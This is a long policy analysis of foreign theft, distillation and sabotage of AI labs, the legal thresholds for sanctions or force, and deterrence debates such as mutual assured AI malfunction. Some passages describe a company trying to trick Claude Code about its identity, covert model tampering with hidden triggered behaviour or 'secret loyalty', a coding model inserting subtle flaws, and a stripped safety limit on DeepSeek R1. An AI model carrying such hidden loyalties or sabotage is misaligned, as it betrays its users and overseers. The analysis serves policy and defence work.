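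Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the sanctions entries for the partnerships. The sanctions freeze the partnerships' property, ban Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, and cut them off from the American banking system, but exempt imported goods. Sanctioning an incubator also gives other investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

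A State Department spokesman called trade secret theft a serious threat to "economic, foreign policy, and national security interests", according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Two months earlier, Chhabria had found that prosecutors had not proved any intent to help China's government. These positions are compatible because a theft can harm a country even if no foreign government ordered it. But the United States treated the theft as a national security matter without showing that another state was behind it.

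China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### Distillation through disguised accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Answers that include the stronger model's written reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. Developers also use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model.

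In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models without permission. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

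| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An organised campaign since at least late 2024 to train its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Use of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Use of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve coding, customer service and other skills |
| MiniMax | Use of Claude and Gemini in late 2025 to improve the reasoning and coding of its M2 model |
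| StepFun | Use of Claude and GPT models in late 2025 and early 2026 to improve its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | Extraction of billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026 |

American labs restrict where customers may use their models. The agencies say the companies got around this through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a lab blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

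Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

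The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, which is a stronger claim than the volume of data suggests. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even a hundred billion tokens of distilled answers would be less than 1% of that. Still, developers can use a small amount of very good data late in training, when it has much more effect than ordinary text from the internet. Some evidence also suggests that the companies depended on distillation. A person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Z.AI missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation.

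A company that distils a model through disguised accounts breaks the lab's terms of use and may deceive the lab about who the customer is. But it uses a service the lab sells, and it never gets the model's weights. It still needs its own chips and engineers, and its model may be worse than the original. The lab can also close accounts, hide the model's reasoning or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter the answers it gives suspected distillers.

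None of those defences would help a lab after someone had stolen its weights. The thief would have the whole model at once and could run it without the lab's supervision or safety measures, a danger that ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes. Governments therefore have grounds to treat weight theft as much more serious than distillation, even though distillation is what they have been able to document so far.

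### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies wrote that the six companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accused Beijing of probably knowing about the distillation, but not of ordering, paying for or carrying it out. By contrast, when the United States blamed China for the Microsoft Exchange hack in 2021, it said with high confidence that the hackers were affiliated with the MSS.

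The difference matters in international law, because a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled the company, but not if it only knew about the conduct. Beijing might still have breached the disputed duty of due diligence, though it is unclear whether that duty would cover violations of a supplier's terms. The wording also gives Beijing less to answer for than a direct accusation would, which may have suited an administration trying to preserve a trade truce.

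In July, China objected to American threats of sanctions and called on the United States to stop politicising technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In October, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate and owe their progress to long-term research and investment, as 李 (2026) reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*. That response does not address the specific allegations, and a company can obey the host country's laws and still break its supplier's terms.

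### What followed the advisory

The harshest measure under discussion was adding companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which companies may not send controlled American technology without a licence. Before the advisory came out, a panel of officials from several departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, it had still not listed any Chinese AI company over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

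The government then took two broader measures. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad, where they had been renting chips they could not import.

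Neither measure penalised distillation, and the sanctions of 19 October concerned Ding's theft, so the six companies seem to have faced no charges or sanctions for distillation by early December. But the chip rule could hurt them more than sanctions on a small contractor would. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's delayed model could slip into 2027, although in late November the company released a smaller one that it said could match models about three or four times the size.

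The decision to hold back on the Entity List fits earlier cases, in which the United States accused China and then avoided measures that might upset trade talks. The chip rule fits less well, since it was bound to anger Beijing. One difference is that officials can impose export controls without proving that a particular company did anything wrong. The government can defend them as a way to protect an American lead in AI, whatever it thinks of distillation.

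AI labs have done much of the defensive work themselves. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation with Claude, which had been one way to extract Claude's reasoning, and separated its older and newer models more strictly. A lab can lawfully make these changes because they are to its own service, unlike companies that want to hack back.

### Could the labs keep a state out?

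In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a scale for the security of model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a lab at that level should usually be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states' hackers, in routine operations |
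| 5 | The same hackers, when the target is a top priority |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. Security at that level would protect them against most criminals but not skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was "well below" what they would need against China.

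Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, since an outsider could miss secret defences. But Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in an August risk report, which described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who exploit several unknown software flaws together, as "out of scope" for the company's current protections. Anthropic added that no other leading developer could stop them either. Insiders matter because Ding took Google's designs using only an employee's access.

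Better security would slow the labs down. They would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. A lab that did all this alone could fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require labs to do more, which would at least put the same burden on all of them. Rosen also wants the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and expert help.

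Foreign spy agencies might now want AI companies' research discoveries as well as their model weights. In the same week as the Financial Times report, the National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A state that stole those discoveries could use them to read other countries' secrets, and the theft would look more like traditional espionage than an attempt to help a company compete.

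Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun hiring from US intelligence agencies to defend themselves. The head of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, said foreign spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

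## Would state theft or sabotage at an AI lab cross these thresholds?

No government has yet had to respond in public to stolen model weights or a wrecked training run, but the existing thresholds give a fair idea of what would happen. Imagine an AI lab in California that has just trained a powerful model and not yet released it. Officers of a foreign intelligence service break into its network from abroad. Nobody is hurt, and US investigators have high confidence about who did it. What the officers do next could take four forms:

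- Case A: They copy the model's weights and give them to a company at home, which builds a commercial product on them.
- Case B: They copy the same weights, but their government keeps them for its armed forces.
- Case C: They destroy the lab's stored models and halt training for several weeks.
- Case D: They secretly alter the model so that it performs worse or favours their government. The lab releases it and discovers the change months later.

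| Test | A: copied for a company | B: copied for the army | C: models destroyed | D: model altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal law | Hacking and trade secret theft; perhaps economic espionage | Hacking and economic espionage | Hacking and damage to computers | Hacking and damage to computers |
| US cyber sanctions order | Theft clause applies | Only the clause on unauthorised access clearly applies | Disruption clause applies | Clause on the integrity of information applies |
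| EU sanctions | Strong case | Weaker case | Strong case if losses are large | Depends on who used the model |
| Prohibited intervention | No | No | Only if meant to force a political choice | Probably not |
| Use of force | No | No | Probably not | Only if serious physical harm follows |
| Nearest precedent | Westinghouse | Military aircraft designs | Las Vegas Sands | SolarWinds |

### When a company gets the weights

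The weights of an unreleased model almost certainly count as a trade secret. American law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It doesn't matter that a training run produced the weights rather than an employee. Reasonable steps don't have to defeat the world's best hackers, even if a defence lawyer might argue that a lab with security at RAND's level 3 had not done enough against a foreign state. Google's chip designs kept their protection even though Linwei Ding could copy them with an ordinary employee's access. A lab loses the protection if it publishes the weights.

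Prosecutors could therefore charge the officers in case A with hacking and trade secret theft. Economic espionage would be harder to prove, because prosecutors must connect the theft to a benefit for a foreign government, which they failed to do against Ding. Intelligence officers are much closer to their government than Ding was to Beijing, but if the company receiving the secrets is private, the officers could still argue that only the company was meant to benefit.

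The American sanctions order fits case A well, since its theft clause covers intellectual property taken for commercial advantage. The Treasury could also sanction the company that received the weights if the company knew that someone had stolen them by computer. That knowledge would be easier to prove than it was for the drawings from the Ohio motor factory, because a company that suddenly receives a finished model from a spy agency can hardly believe the model has an innocent source. The agency could make the proof harder by training a second model on the stolen one's answers and handing over only the second. The State Department could also use the trade secrets law under which it sanctioned Ding's start-up.

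If the lab were in Paris, several of the EU's factors, such as the economic loss and the benefit to others, would also support sanctions, though the member states would have to agree to impose them.

The Westinghouse case is the nearest precedent, because a military officer allegedly copied the company's secret pipe designs for the benefit of a state-owned company. But stolen model weights can be used as soon as a company has enough suitable chips and some engineers, while using the pipe designs requires years of construction. American prosecutors charged the officer four years after the alleged theft. If charges over stolen weights took as long, the thieves would already have used the model and it would be obsolete.

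### When the army keeps them

Case B could harm the United States more than case A, but it fits the sanctions order less well. The theft clause requires commercial advantage or private gain, and an army that uses a model to plan operations seeks neither. The officers also have not disrupted anything, because the lab's own copy still works.

Officials could instead rely on the newer clause on unauthorised access, because they could easily argue that a rival army with a leading American model is a significant threat. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, the international lawyer Kurosaki (2026) points out that the Biden administration put export controls on advanced model weights because it judged them necessary for national security. The controls ended in May 2025, but the judgement remains on record. The trade secrets law used against Ding's start-up does not require a commercial motive either.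 An army would probably hire a company to run the model, and the Treasury could sanction that company for knowingly receiving stolen property even if the spies had no commercial motive.

Case B is easier than case A under criminal law, because an officer who steals a trade secret for his own country's armed forces plainly intends to benefit a foreign government. The economic espionage charge therefore applies without any argument about who gained.

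It is unclear whether prosecutors would bring that charge, because the United States accepts a good deal of spying for national security. The case of Su Bin, who went to prison for helping to steal data on American military aircraft, suggests that they might. But fighter jet designs have an obvious military purpose, whereas the stolen model would also have civilian uses. Su was also a businessman whom Canadian police could arrest, not a government officer working from a foreign capital.

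The theft of federal personnel records in 2015 is a less encouraging precedent, since nobody faced charges or sanctions for it. Kurosaki thinks the comparison fails because those files held information about American capability, whereas weights "are that capability itself". This is only partly right, because the lab keeps its copy and the United States loses only its exclusive possession of the model. But a foreign army can use stolen weights immediately, which it cannot do with a list of government employees.

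The United States has little basis in international law for objecting to either theft. Copying a file does not compel a government to change its policy, so it is not prohibited intervention, and it causes none of the harm that would make it a use of force. The remaining question is whether it violates sovereignty, and Kurosaki sorts governments into three camps on this. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to a country's computers violates its sovereignty. Most Western states require physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a rule at all, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

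American caution leaves the National Security Agency freer to enter foreign networks, but it also leaves Washington without a clear basis for calling the theft of weights unlawful under international law. Without a breach of international law, the United States could not take countermeasures, such as breaking into the servers that run the stolen model and disabling them. It could still bring charges, expel diplomats and impose sanctions, and allies could do the same under their own laws. Kurosaki objects that these measures only punish the thief afterwards and do not amount to a joint finding that the thief broke international law. Still, losing the option of countermeasures may matter little in practice, because a government that has stolen a file can keep spare copies, and disabling one set of servers would not get the secret back.

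### When the intruders destroy the models

Case C meets the Treasury's threshold most easily, because wiping a lab's models plainly disrupts its network. The criminal charges would resemble those over NotPetya. European sanctions would depend mostly on how much the lab lost, which could be enormous if it had no offline copies and had to retrain its models.

Even so, the destruction probably wouldn't count as a use of force. As at the Ohio factory, valuable data was lost and work stopped, but nothing was physically broken. Judging by the response to NotPetya, larger financial losses are unlikely to change that. The United States would have a much stronger claim if the officers had instead caused physical damage by switching off the cooling and burning out thousands of chips.

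The distinction between physical damage and deleted data can look arbitrary. Montgomery (2026), a retired American admiral, told Congress that Iran had used drones and missiles to damage American data centres in the region during that year's war. A missile that stopped a training run for a month would count as force under any definition, but malware that caused the same delay by wiping the models probably would not.

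Whether the operation counts as intervention depends on what the officers wanted. Law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that the intended outcome of corrupting a country's data matters more than the corruption itself. Wiping the models to help a competitor would not be coercion, but the same damage would be coercion if the officers threatened to return unless Washington lifted its limits on chip exports.

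The Sony hackers also destroyed data, ruining about 70% of the studio's computers according to Friedman, but their public demand sets that attack apart. The Las Vegas Sands attack, which brought a slow and mild response, is closer to case C because the hackers made no known demand and the company disclosed little. A lab could also keep quiet about a wiped training run, since its customers would not notice. The two cases differ most in the government's own interest in the victim. Some federal agencies now depend on AI labs to do their work, while none needed a casino, so officials may respond more strongly to an attack on a lab. Their response would still depend on whether the culprit was North Korea or a major trading partner.

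### When the intruders alter a model in secret

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides secret tampering with AI models into two kinds. Sabotage makes a model less capable, and ordinary performance tests have a good chance of revealing it. Subversion makes a model serve the attacker's interests. Its crudest form is a political slant, which testers can also find fairly easily. A hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances is harder to find, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it already feasible. They also describe a model with a "secret loyalty" that would pursue the attacker's aims in any situation, but they thought the models of the time could not do this.

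In 2025 a security researcher working alone altered the behaviour of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 so that users could get past its safety limits, which is some evidence that the risk is real. Labs can screen their training data, test and inspect finished models, and monitor them in use, but Banerjee and Aarne consider all of these defences underdeveloped.

They also thought states were unlikely to bother with sabotage yet, partly because AI was not central to weapons. That reason is already out of date. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that American forces have used AI tools for real-time targeting in operations against Iran.

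The sanctions order covers case D almost word for word, because it lists compromising the integrity of information stored on a computer as a harm. Altered data also counts as damage under the hacking statute. But the sabotage would be hard to prove. Models make mistakes for many innocent reasons, so investigators would first have to show that someone had tampered with this one. They would then have to find traces of a break-in that might be a year old, whereas investigators of the Sony attack knew the day it had happened.

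Legal tests based on harm would also apply late, because, as Kurosaki points out, nobody can prove that an altered model has lost some of its function until it misbehaves, even if a lawyer could argue that the loss began with the tampering. He also doubts that secret manipulation counts as intervention, because it leaves the victim's government free to choose its policies. The Tallinn experts complicate that view by giving altered election returns as an example of intervention, although a hacker who changes a vote count doesn't threaten anyone either. A tampered model that changed the outcome of official decisions would be closer to that example than one that gave officials slanted advice.

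If the altered model caused deaths, such as in a hospital or a weapons system, the victim's government could call the operation a use of force and perhaps an armed attack. Self-defence would still be hard to justify, because the lab would presumably withdraw the model once it learned of the change, leaving no attack to stop. Corn and Jensen think corrupting training data is unlikely to amount even to a use of force.

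SolarWinds is the nearest precedent because Russian spies tampered with a trusted supplier's product and went unnoticed for months. Its customers could delete the backdoor and search their networks for intruders, but the customers of an altered model would have to doubt everything it had produced for them. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts subtle flaws into its code. The developer discovers this after nine months, when companies and agencies have already built the code into their systems and can't tell which parts are safe.

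The United States would also be in an awkward position because it has done similar things itself. Besides the Crypto AG operation, Corn and Jensen recount that in the early 1980s it supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that led to a pipeline disaster. That history would not stop the United States from responding, just as its own spying did not stop it after SolarWinds. If federal agencies had used the altered model, sanctions would be fairly likely, based on past practice.

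### Are AI labs critical infrastructure?

AI was not one of the sixteen American critical infrastructure sectors in August 2026, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reported that industry groups were still lobbying to have it added in late November. Labs and data centres may still have a claim to belong to the information technology sector, and the director of CISA can add individual companies to a sector under a programme that began in July. Bob Kolasky, a former head of the agency's risk management centre, told CyberScoop that he expected companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually.

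A presidential order of June 2026 has caused confusion. Kurosaki describes it as telling agencies to prioritise defending AI systems as critical national infrastructure, while Cybersecurity Dive emphasises early government access to new models for security testing and the use of AI to defend federal networks. The order did not create a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector.

CISA has proposed four conditions for creating a new critical infrastructure sector. Its members must provide a common function, their disruption must seriously harm the country, existing rules must fail to manage the risk, and the sector must benefit from coordination. The second condition is the hardest for AI labs to meet. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that banks, power companies, the armed forces and civilian agencies all rely on AI built on a handful of models, so a flaw in one could spread widely.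 *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) likewise finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to how critical infrastructure works. But both points concern models already in use. The loss of an unreleased model, as in case C, would badly hurt the lab, but hospitals and banks would keep running.

Designation would mainly help a lab before an attack. The government would choose an agency to lead on AI security, decide which companies belonged to the sector, and give them threat intelligence and help after incidents, often for free. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that the system relies on voluntary partnerships, so designation alone would not let the government order companies to meet a security standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore also wants Congress to authorise minimum standards.

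Designating labs as critical infrastructure would do less for the government's response. The Treasury can already sanction whoever wipes or alters a lab's models. The order's infrastructure clause would not fit case B even after designation, because copying a file doesn't obviously harm a computer or compromise a service. The voluntary UN norm on critical infrastructure would apply to damage and disruption, but it barely covers theft.

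Opponents of designation have both practical and political objections. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicts a fight over which department would be in charge, like the one that has delayed the creation of a space sector. Kolasky warns that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they work. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA is shifting its focus from whole sectors to the systems that matter most. Boguslaw's unnamed sources fear that designation would mostly help AI companies and federal police share information about the industry's critics. Congress could address that concern by limiting what companies may share.

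### Would rivals sabotage a leading lab?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a lab should expect case C, or something worse, if it comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They argue that a country that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it would behave well. They would be able to stop it, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, most labs have weak security, and advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and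 finally to physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that serve them.

They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recommend that governments make it more orderly by agreeing which projects are intolerable, setting out escalating responses and letting each other verify what they are building. The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next.

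Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals cannot reliably see each other's progress. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, finds the proposed limits unclear and hard to monitor. David Abecassis adds that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections allow months or years. They also say that vague limits can still deter, citing the American power grid, which no rival has taken down even though nobody has published exactly what the response would be. This is weak evidence, because a rival might have left the grid alone for other reasons, and Volt Typhoon's hackers have prepared to attack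 it.

A more damaging criticism, made by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because it would push the country towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. That is a reasonable defence of a more modest claim, but it means accepting that threats of sabotage might only slow a determined government down.

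Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a few months into an unbeatable advantage. Nobody has observed such a recursion, so both positions are forecasts.

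The theory also requires labs to have a particular level of security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that a lab must be secure enough to keep its models from criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. If press reports about their security are right, OpenAI and Anthropic may roughly meet both conditions without intending to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if labs became very resistant to hacking, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The protection that would prevent cases A and B would therefore also remove a rival's less violent options for stopping the project.

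Some of the critics would rather lower the stakes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry robust enough to survive an attack.

### Could that sabotage be lawful?

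Hendrycks and Khoja write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. *Article XII* of the draft treaty against superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It also cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

Article 51 allows self-defense only against an armed attack, which many states take to include an imminent one. Training a model is not an attack, and a government that trains one may never intend to attack anyone with it. Corn and Jensen concluded in early 2024 that China's development of AI was extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. AI has become far more capable since, which makes a possible attack more dangerous but does not show that anyone has decided to launch one. Members of a treaty could consent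 in advance to action on their own territory, but the treaty could not give them a right to attack a country that had refused to sign.

These requirements apply whatever weapon a state uses. *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (Gill and Ducheine, 2013) starts from the premise that the same law governs all force. Hackers who set fire to a data centre would need the same justification as pilots who bombed it. The Charter also forbids threats of force, so a government that openly threatened to bomb a rival's data centres could break the law even if it never attacked.

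During a war, the legality of attacking a lab's data centre would depend on whether it was a military objective. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), written after attacks on Amazon's data centres, explains that a civilian object can become one if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action. A lab whose models help an army choose targets is therefore more exposed than one that serves only businesses.

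Sabotage that falls short of force has a better chance of being lawful. Corn and Jensen think the United States could disrupt China's AI development with carefully designed cyber operations without breaking international law, though they do not advocate it. France and the African Union would disagree, since they regard the unauthorised access itself as a violation. Even on Corn and Jensen's view, the operation must not be coercive, which makes it hard to use as a deterrent. A secret operation that only delayed a rival might meet that condition, but a public threat to keep wrecking the rival's projects until it abandoned superintelligence would be an attempt to dictate its policy, and so would look much more like prohibited intervention.

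Corn and Jensen's reasoning would also protect foreign saboteurs. If the United States may secretly corrupt Chinese training data, it would struggle to argue that China broke international law by doing the same to an American lab, as in case D.

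## Would a declared threat of punishment protect AI labs?

Besides helping AI labs improve their security, a government can try to deter attacks by convincing foreign states that the punishment would outweigh the gain. The United States has been punishing foreign hackers since 2014, so there is a record to check this idea against.

### Did earlier punishments stop the hacking?

The sanctions that the Treasury imposed in January 2015 over the Sony attack did not stop North Korea. According to the criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, the hackers who attacked Sony stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 by sending false payment orders in its name. In May 2017 they released WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

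Prosecutors published charges over North Korean hacking in 2018 and 2021, but the country's thefts grew. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts its cryptocurrency thefts since 2017 at $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Of the 2026 total, $6.3 billion came from a single theft from the exchange Binance. ynet attributes that theft to TraderTraitor, a group working for the regime whose members pose as recruiters on LinkedIn and break into software suppliers. Without it, the 2026 total would be about $1.1 billion, still above the average of $600 million a year from 2017 to 2025. The money helps pay for nuclear weapons and missiles, and sanctions may have encouraged the thefts by closing off legal ways to earn it.

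Since the Sony hack, nobody has publicly accused North Korea of attacking another American studio to stop a film. The response to the hack may have helped deter such attacks, or studios may have avoided making films about North Korea.

Russia's GRU was also hard to deter. The United States had sanctioned it twice and charged its officers over NotPetya, but it still attacked Ukrainian government computers shortly before the 2022 invasion. Russia was about to start a war, so it had little reason to worry about another indictment. On the day of the invasion, an attack on a network owned by the American company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, and the United States and the European Union blamed Russia.

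Chinese intrusions into companies fell after the 2014 charges but did not end, and researchers still dispute why they fell. *Dark models* (Lee 2026) describes a contractor group that hacked for clients including the MSS and the PLA from May 2018 until June 2026. Its targets included NASA and the US Senate, and in September 2024 it broke into Department of Energy laboratories. The group kept working while the Treasury sanctioned one similar contractor after another. The Justice Department seized its internet domains in August 2026.

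Friedman accepts that sanctions and charges have not stopped foreign hacking. He argues that they bring heavier consequences for hacking and expose the hackers, and that deterrence will be "cumulative, partial, and contested". But he concedes that the consequences are not yet severe enough to change adversaries' behaviour much. His claim is hard to test, since continued hacking fits it about as well as a decline would.

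Siebens and Pytlak blame governments for applying deterrence inconsistently. They cite two goals from a report that President Trump ordered in 2017: no cyberattacks on the United States that amounted to a use of force, and a lasting reduction in less destructive ones. The first goal seems to have been met, at least on the public record, but the second plainly has not. Deterrence may therefore work best against attacks that could start a war, which states already have the most reason to avoid.

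Nguyen (2022) is more hopeful in *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a doctoral dissertation on criminal charges against hackers who are unlikely ever to stand trial. Nguyen argues that such charges can deter people who want status, for themselves or their country, because the charges brand them as criminals, but do little to deter people who want money. This would explain why Chinese intrusions fell after May 2014 while North Korea kept stealing. Nguyen also reports that the Iranians behind the SamSam ransomware stopped as soon as prosecutors published the charges, which Nguyen explains by classing them as thrill-seekers. That label is surprising for people who demanded ransoms, and it shows how easily one can choose a motive to fit the result. Nguyen acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proved that the charges caused any decline.

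It would be difficult to prove that the threat worked, because nobody can count the attacks that foreign states decided not to make. The United States also punishes the states that hack it most, so those states will tend to look undeterred even if they would have done worse without the punishment.

### The proposal for an AI deterrence strategy

In July 2026 researchers from RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organisations proposed a deterrence strategy specifically for AI. Their paper, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the United States commit to responses such as sanctions if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure.

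The strategy would have two parts. A detailed and mostly secret plan would help officials match responses to different kinds of attack, including theft of model weights, sabotage, tampering with suppliers and coercion of AI companies' staff. A short public statement would warn foreign governments but leave the exact response vague. Outside researchers could draft the principles and work out which legal powers are missing, but only senior officials could get government departments to agree, and no office is currently responsible for doing so. Gekker and colleagues would count the strategy a success if attacks became less frequent and less severe, since they do not expect it to deter every attack.

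They based their priorities on a workshop of fourteen experts, who scored possible projects for importance. The deterrence strategy came first with an average of 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence with the labs at 46.75. (The heading of the section on the strategy ranks it tenth, but the scores put it first, so the heading looks like a mistake.)

The lead is less impressive than it sounds because the ranking depends mostly on how many experts gave the top mark. They gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a scale on which a 5 is worth 100 and a 4 only 10. The strategy's average of 46.89 is possible only if nine of the fourteen experts scored it, with four giving it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. Those marks average 4 out of 5, compared with about 4.3 for intelligence sharing. The experts also disagreed about the strategy more than about most projects, and it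 missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

Some of the people behind the ranking have a financial interest in AI security. Irregular sells security testing to AI labs and governments. Two of its co-founders, who hold shares in the company, co-wrote the paper, and its researchers helped design the study. The paper discloses these ties and names recommendations that could bring Irregular business, such as new standards and audits. The deterrence strategy isn't one of them. RAND also had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

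### Has any government made such a threat?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly declared how it would punish the theft of model weights or the sabotage of an AI lab. The United States has come closest, mostly over distillation.

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House science office accused foreign groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The office promised to share information with AI companies and to "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message the next day. In July the threat became more specific but still concerned distillation, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

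A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that officials would have 180 days to identify the foreign groups extracting American models, and would then publish a list. The president could freeze the listed groups' assets but would not have to. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April, but it is still several steps from becoming law. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (2026) objects that the bill's definition of extraction relies too heavily on companies' terms of service, which vary, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. If a government threatened sanctions over every such violation, it would soon have to ignore some of them.

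The US may have a secret policy. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the Trump administration has not published its framework for advanced AI models, so outsiders can't be sure what it covers. But a secret policy can deter a foreign government only if someone tells that government about it.

### Would the threat work?

The case for a declared threat rests on four premises:

1. Foreign states now expect to pay little for attacking an AI lab.
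2. They would believe the threat.
3. The United States could identify the culprit soon enough to carry it out.
4. The punishment would cost the culprit more than it gained.

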